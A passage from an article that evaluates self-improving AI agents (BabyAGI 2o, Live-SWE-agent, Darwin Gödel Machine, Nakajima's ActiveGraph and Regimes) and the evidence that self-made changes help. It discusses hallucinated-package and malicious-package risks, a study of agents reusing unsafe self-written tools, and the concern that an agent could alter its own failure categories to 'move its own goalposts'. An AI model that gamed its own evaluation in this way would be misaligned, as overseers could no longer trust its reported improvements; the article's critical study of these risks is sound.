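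Attackers don't seem to have exploited this much so far. Of the 2,282 names the LLMs invented, people registered 25, or 1.1%, within about six months, and Churilov identified malware in one of them. If the registered names come up about as often as the rest, roughly one Python package mention in 2,000 would be an invented name that somebody has since registered, usually with no known malware. That is a small risk for one run, but the agent takes it every time it installs something. Churilov didn't test agents that can look packages up, which might make fewer mistakes, but BabyAGI 2o can't look anything up until it writes a tool to do so.

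A wrong name can also belong to an existing package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied coding LLMs that run on a user's own computer. Half of the wrong names they flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One of these lookalikes was `pil`. The flyer task could easily lead to that mistake, because Python code imports Pillow, a popular image-editing library, as `PIL`. An LLM that reads an error about a missing `PIL` might ask for `pil`, and it wouldn't get Pillow.

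Even a package with the right name isn't always safe. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM itself to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they stayed up for about 40 minutes and contained code designed to collect environment variables, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them to an outside server. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing one of the two versions was enough to trigger the theft.

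Nakajima instructs users to run `pip install litellm`, which normally fetches the newest version, so anyone who did so during those 40 minutes could have had their keys stolen before the agent wrote any code. LiteLLM advises users to specify a known safe version. `install_package` would also accept a version number, but the system prompt contains no instruction for the LLM to give one.

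## Testing whether self-made changes help

A self-building agent can write a new function without getting better at its tasks. Testing whether the function helps requires running the agent with and without it, using the same LLM and tasks. WEEL's trial of BabyAGI 2o could not show whether a new function helped, because the LLM probably differed too.

The test also needs held-out questions, meaning ones that weren't used to devise the change. Suppose an agent fails to total an expense report and writes a function to fix the problem. If the function only works for reports laid out like that one, a retest on the same report will look like a success. Some changes also make things worse, so the agent needs a record that lets somebody undo them.

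Nakajima's documentation for the two 2024 programs reports no test of whether self-made changes help. Better evidence comes from other people's agents and from experiments he ran in 2026. The idea of storing self-written code predates BabyAGI 2. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. Voyager revised its programs until a verifier confirmed that they worked, then kept them for reuse.

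### Making tools during a task

Live-SWE-agent, which fixes problems in existing software, is the system most like BabyAGI 2o. It extends an agent of about 100 lines of code that can only run shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. While working on a problem, the LLM can write small programs and use them as tools, and after each step the agent prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. One of these tools replaces text in a file and prints a warning if it can't find that text. The standard command for replacing text, `sed`, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an LLM could wrongly conclude that its edit had worked.

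Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, in which tests check each fix. They compared the agent with the simpler one it extends:

| LLM | Solved without self-made tools | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

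The gains are modest but appear in all four comparisons. They were also cheap. With Claude, the average cost per problem rose from 56 to 68 cents. Some of the difference could be noise, because each agent made only one attempt per problem and the researchers reused existing baseline results where they could instead of running both versions side by side.

A smaller experiment on 50 of the problems showed a larger gain. Claude solved 31 without making tools and 38 when it was invited to make them and reminded after each step. With the invitation in the initial prompt but no later reminders, it solved 32. No version had reminders without tool-making, so part of the gain might come from making the LLM stop and reconsider.

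GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker LLM, fell from 22 solved to seven on the same 50 problems. It often got stuck in a loop and seemed to miss the purpose of making tools. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger LLMs benefit more, but on the full benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro gained no more than GPT-5 Mini. Tool-making seems to require a certain level of ability, but it isn't clear that the benefit keeps growing above that level.

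This is decent evidence for BabyAGI 2o's basic approach, given a capable LLM. The comparison is inexact because Live-SWE-agent, unlike BabyAGI 2o, can do almost anything from the start through shell commands. Live-SWE-agent also discards its tools after each problem, so the experiment didn't test BabyAGI 2's premise that an agent becomes more capable as its collection of tools grows.

### Rewriting the agent's own code

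The Darwin Gödel Machine does keep what it writes. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their program starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for shell commands and another for editing files, and repeats three steps:

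1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent analyzes the logs of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The program tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive, provided that it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems in the test, up from 20% for the original. The LLM stayed the same. The improvements included a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and has an LLM pick the best.

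The 50% figure probably overstates the agent's ability somewhat, because the program chose the agent from the archive using many of the same problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested it on Polyglot, a separate benchmark with problems in several programming languages. It scored 28.9%, against 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for an agent that had evolved on Polyglot. Much less of the improvement carried over in the other direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the original.

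They also tested whether it matters that the agents improve themselves. In one variant, the original agent wrote every change, no matter how good the later agents became, and progress slowed early. This is perhaps the best support for Nakajima's idea of a thing that builds itself, since it suggests that agents with better code also made better changes.

Like BabyAGI 2, the Darwin Gödel Machine saves self-written code and builds on it later. But it tests every new version, and it stores whole agents instead of a shared pool of functions, so it never has to search for the right function. Xia and colleagues put the cost of one run at around $22,000, far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

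### Large collections and bad tools

BabyAGI 2's shared pool makes it harder to choose the right function and easier to reuse a faulty one. The July 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues describes both as general risks for agents that collect tools. They warn that adding tools can make an agent more brittle instead of more autonomous unless it validates and documents them.

The survey describes several remedies. MemTool removes tools from the agent's working set so the agent has fewer to choose from. AgentOrchestra validates a new tool before registering it. DRAFT rewrites a tool's documentation rather than its code, since many failures happen when a tool doesn't do what its description leads an LLM to expect. DRAFT seems especially relevant to BabyAGI 2, whose searches depend on descriptions written by an LLM.

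A tool can also work correctly and still be unsafe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, each pair built around a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file, and could write and store a tool to do so. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a file path leading outside the chosen folder. A tool that follows such a path could overwrite a system file.

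An LLM judged whether the agent handled the second task safely. Across eight LLMs, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" for agents built on top LLMs, but in its table only the worst result is that high.) In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the tool was flawed, and in the rest, the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. Testing each tool before storing it would therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe cases.

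In another example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of identifiers such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where the tool missed ages and postal codes that could help someone identify a patient. The tool was good enough for its original job, and its code had not changed.

These figures don't show that storing tools caused the harm, because the researchers didn't run the second tasks with agents that had to write fresh code. Those agents might have made the same mistakes. The LLMs are also more than a year old, and the tasks were designed to expose flaws, so 65.5% is not an estimate of how often an agent would cause trouble in ordinary use. Shao and colleagues propose scanning new tools for flaws and having an LLM check each tool again before reuse, but they tested neither measure.

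### Nakajima's event log

Nakajima's later answer to the problem of bad changes is ActiveGraph, the system behind his remark that self-modification in conventional agents is "invisible and irreversible". It keeps an event log, an append-only record of everything the agent does and every change made to it. His May 2026 paper *The Log is the Agent* explains how the program works out the agent's current state by replaying the log from the beginning, much as a bank could calculate a balance from a list of transactions. If the agent edits one of its prompts, the edit becomes a new event, and the old prompt stays in the log.

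This makes two operations possible. The first, replay, reconstructs an earlier run. LLMs can answer the same prompt differently each time, so ActiveGraph saves their replies and reuses them during replay. In strict mode, ActiveGraph reports the first event that differs from the original run.

Forking copies a run up to a chosen event and continues from there with something changed. If a run has 200 steps and the user changes a setting at step 150, the fork reuses the saved replies for the first 149 steps and runs only the rest. An agent could propose a new prompt, try it in a fork and compare the outcome with the original run, which the fork leaves unchanged.

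A single comparison of this kind would be weak evidence, though, since the LLM's replies after the fork could differ by chance as well as because of the new prompt. A tester would need many runs or many questions to distinguish the prompt's effect from chance. Nakajima does not claim to have done this in *The Log is the Agent*, which does not measure self-improvement. In the paper's worked example, an agent researches three companies using prerecorded replies, which shows only that the log can reproduce a run exactly.

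### The Regimes experiment

Less than three weeks later, Nakajima published a measurement in *Regimes* (2026), which describes a program that repairs an agent and uses held-out questions to decide which repairs to keep. The agent works on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. For each question, the agent searches a history for relevant messages, puts them into a prompt, and has an LLM answer.

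Nakajima ran the program on five random splits of the benchmark, each with 50 questions for devising repairs and 100 held-out questions. He labels each split by its seed, the number that determines the random draw. With seed 7, the process went like this:

1. **Classify the failures.** The agent got ten of the 50 questions wrong. A fixed set of rules sorted these by cause, and in nine cases the agent had found the evidence but still answered incorrectly.
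2. **Restrict the edit.** Each cause corresponds to a part of the agent that the program may change. Here it was the prompt for the LLM that answers the questions.
3. **Propose a patch.** Another call to an LLM, with the failed questions as input, produced a change to that prompt.
4. **Check the patch.** The program rejects any patch that uses unapproved libraries or adds more than 2,000 characters to the prompt.
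5. **Run it in isolation.** This catches patches that crash.
6. **Retest on the 50 questions.** A patch must reduce the targeted type of failure without lowering overall accuracy. Three of the four proposed patches failed here.
7. **Test on the 100 held-out questions.** The program accepts a patch unless accuracy falls. The fourth patch raised it from 74% to 82%, so the program kept it.

The event log records the verdict on every patch, including the rejected ones. The final held-out results for all five splits were:

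| Seed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 101 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four splits and by one point in the fifth. Only the results for seeds 5 and 7 are statistically significant on their own (p = 0.006 and p = 0.039), and only seed 5 remains significant after correcting for the five tests. The splits also overlap because they draw on the same 500 questions, so they aren't independent experiments.

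The result for seed 5 has a further weakness, because the program accepted four patches in a row using the same 100 held-out questions each time. Each decision makes those questions a slightly less independent test, since the program favors patches that happen to do well on them. Nakajima acknowledges this and proposes a final test on a third set of questions.

Of the 44 patches that the LLM wrote across the five splits, 27 failed the retest on the original 50 questions and only two failed on the held-out ones. These counts don't really support Nakajima's claim that the held-out test rejected many patches that worked only on the original questions, and he says as much elsewhere in the paper. The held-out questions are still useful for measuring the gain, which was often smaller on them than on the original questions. In an earlier run, an apparent improvement of 18 points shrank to four.

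### When to stop accepting changes

With seed 101, the program accepted five prompt patches in sequence under an acceptance rule that was too loose, and the agent finished barely better than it started. The third patch had a measured gain of nine points, but the last two had gains of zero and one. A patch that fixed five answers and broke five others still passed because it did not lower overall accuracy.

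Nakajima's explanation that the later patches mostly reworked questions earlier ones had already addressed seems incomplete. He reports that accuracy before each new patch stayed near 79%, but if the third patch had really added nine points, the fourth should have started from about 88%. He estimates that accuracy can vary by two to four points between runs of the same agent, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all.

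He suggests requiring a gain of about two points and stopping when further patches no longer help. That would keep out most of the useless changes, but a strict rule can also reject changes that lead to later gains. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, the best agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents, and a rule that rejected every setback would have ended that lineage.

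Even a good patch can make some answers wrong. The patch for seed 7 included an instruction to use the most recent value when a fact changes over time. The benchmark puts the question "How many times have I worn my new black Converse?" in the category for changing facts, so the LLM applied the rule when it should have added up the occasions. The agent had answered this question correctly before the patch. Nakajima concludes that such instructions should eventually become code that first checks whether a rule applies, but he has not built or tested that code.

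### From better prompts to new tools

Regimes is limited evidence for the claim behind BabyAGI 2 because it didn't create any tools. All but one of the accepted patches reworded a prompt, and the other changed how the agent ranked the messages it had found. Getting better at reading chat histories doesn't count as gaining a new ability in the sense of the 2024 programs.

It is also unclear how much sorting the failures contributed. Nakajima didn't compare Regimes with a simpler program that shows an LLM the failed questions, lets it propose any change and applies the same tests. He calls this the main open question. The sorting relies on the benchmark's record of where the evidence for each answer is, which an agent doing ordinary work wouldn't have.

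A person also supplied much of the machinery. Nakajima estimates that a self-improvement loop is about 80 percent measurement and 20 percent searching for improvements. He also doesn't let the agent change its own categories of failure, because it could then "move its own goalposts". This is sensible, but it complicates his goal of finding the simplest thing that can build itself. Even if the part that writes the changes is small, the part that judges them has to be fairly elaborate and outside the agent's control.

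In his 2026 talk, Nakajima described two projects that come closer to the original idea. In one, a research agent built on ActiveGraph found an error in its own code, asked for permission to fix it and wrote a correction, which he merged. In the other, he used AI coding tools to improve an entry for a Pokémon card game competition, made up of a deck and a program to play it. He estimated that 20 to 30 of about 80 proposed changes passed their tests, and said the entry's score gradually rose. Both projects changed code, but he gave no before-and-after comparison for the research agent, and the Pokémon project improved the game-playing program rather than the AI agent working on it.
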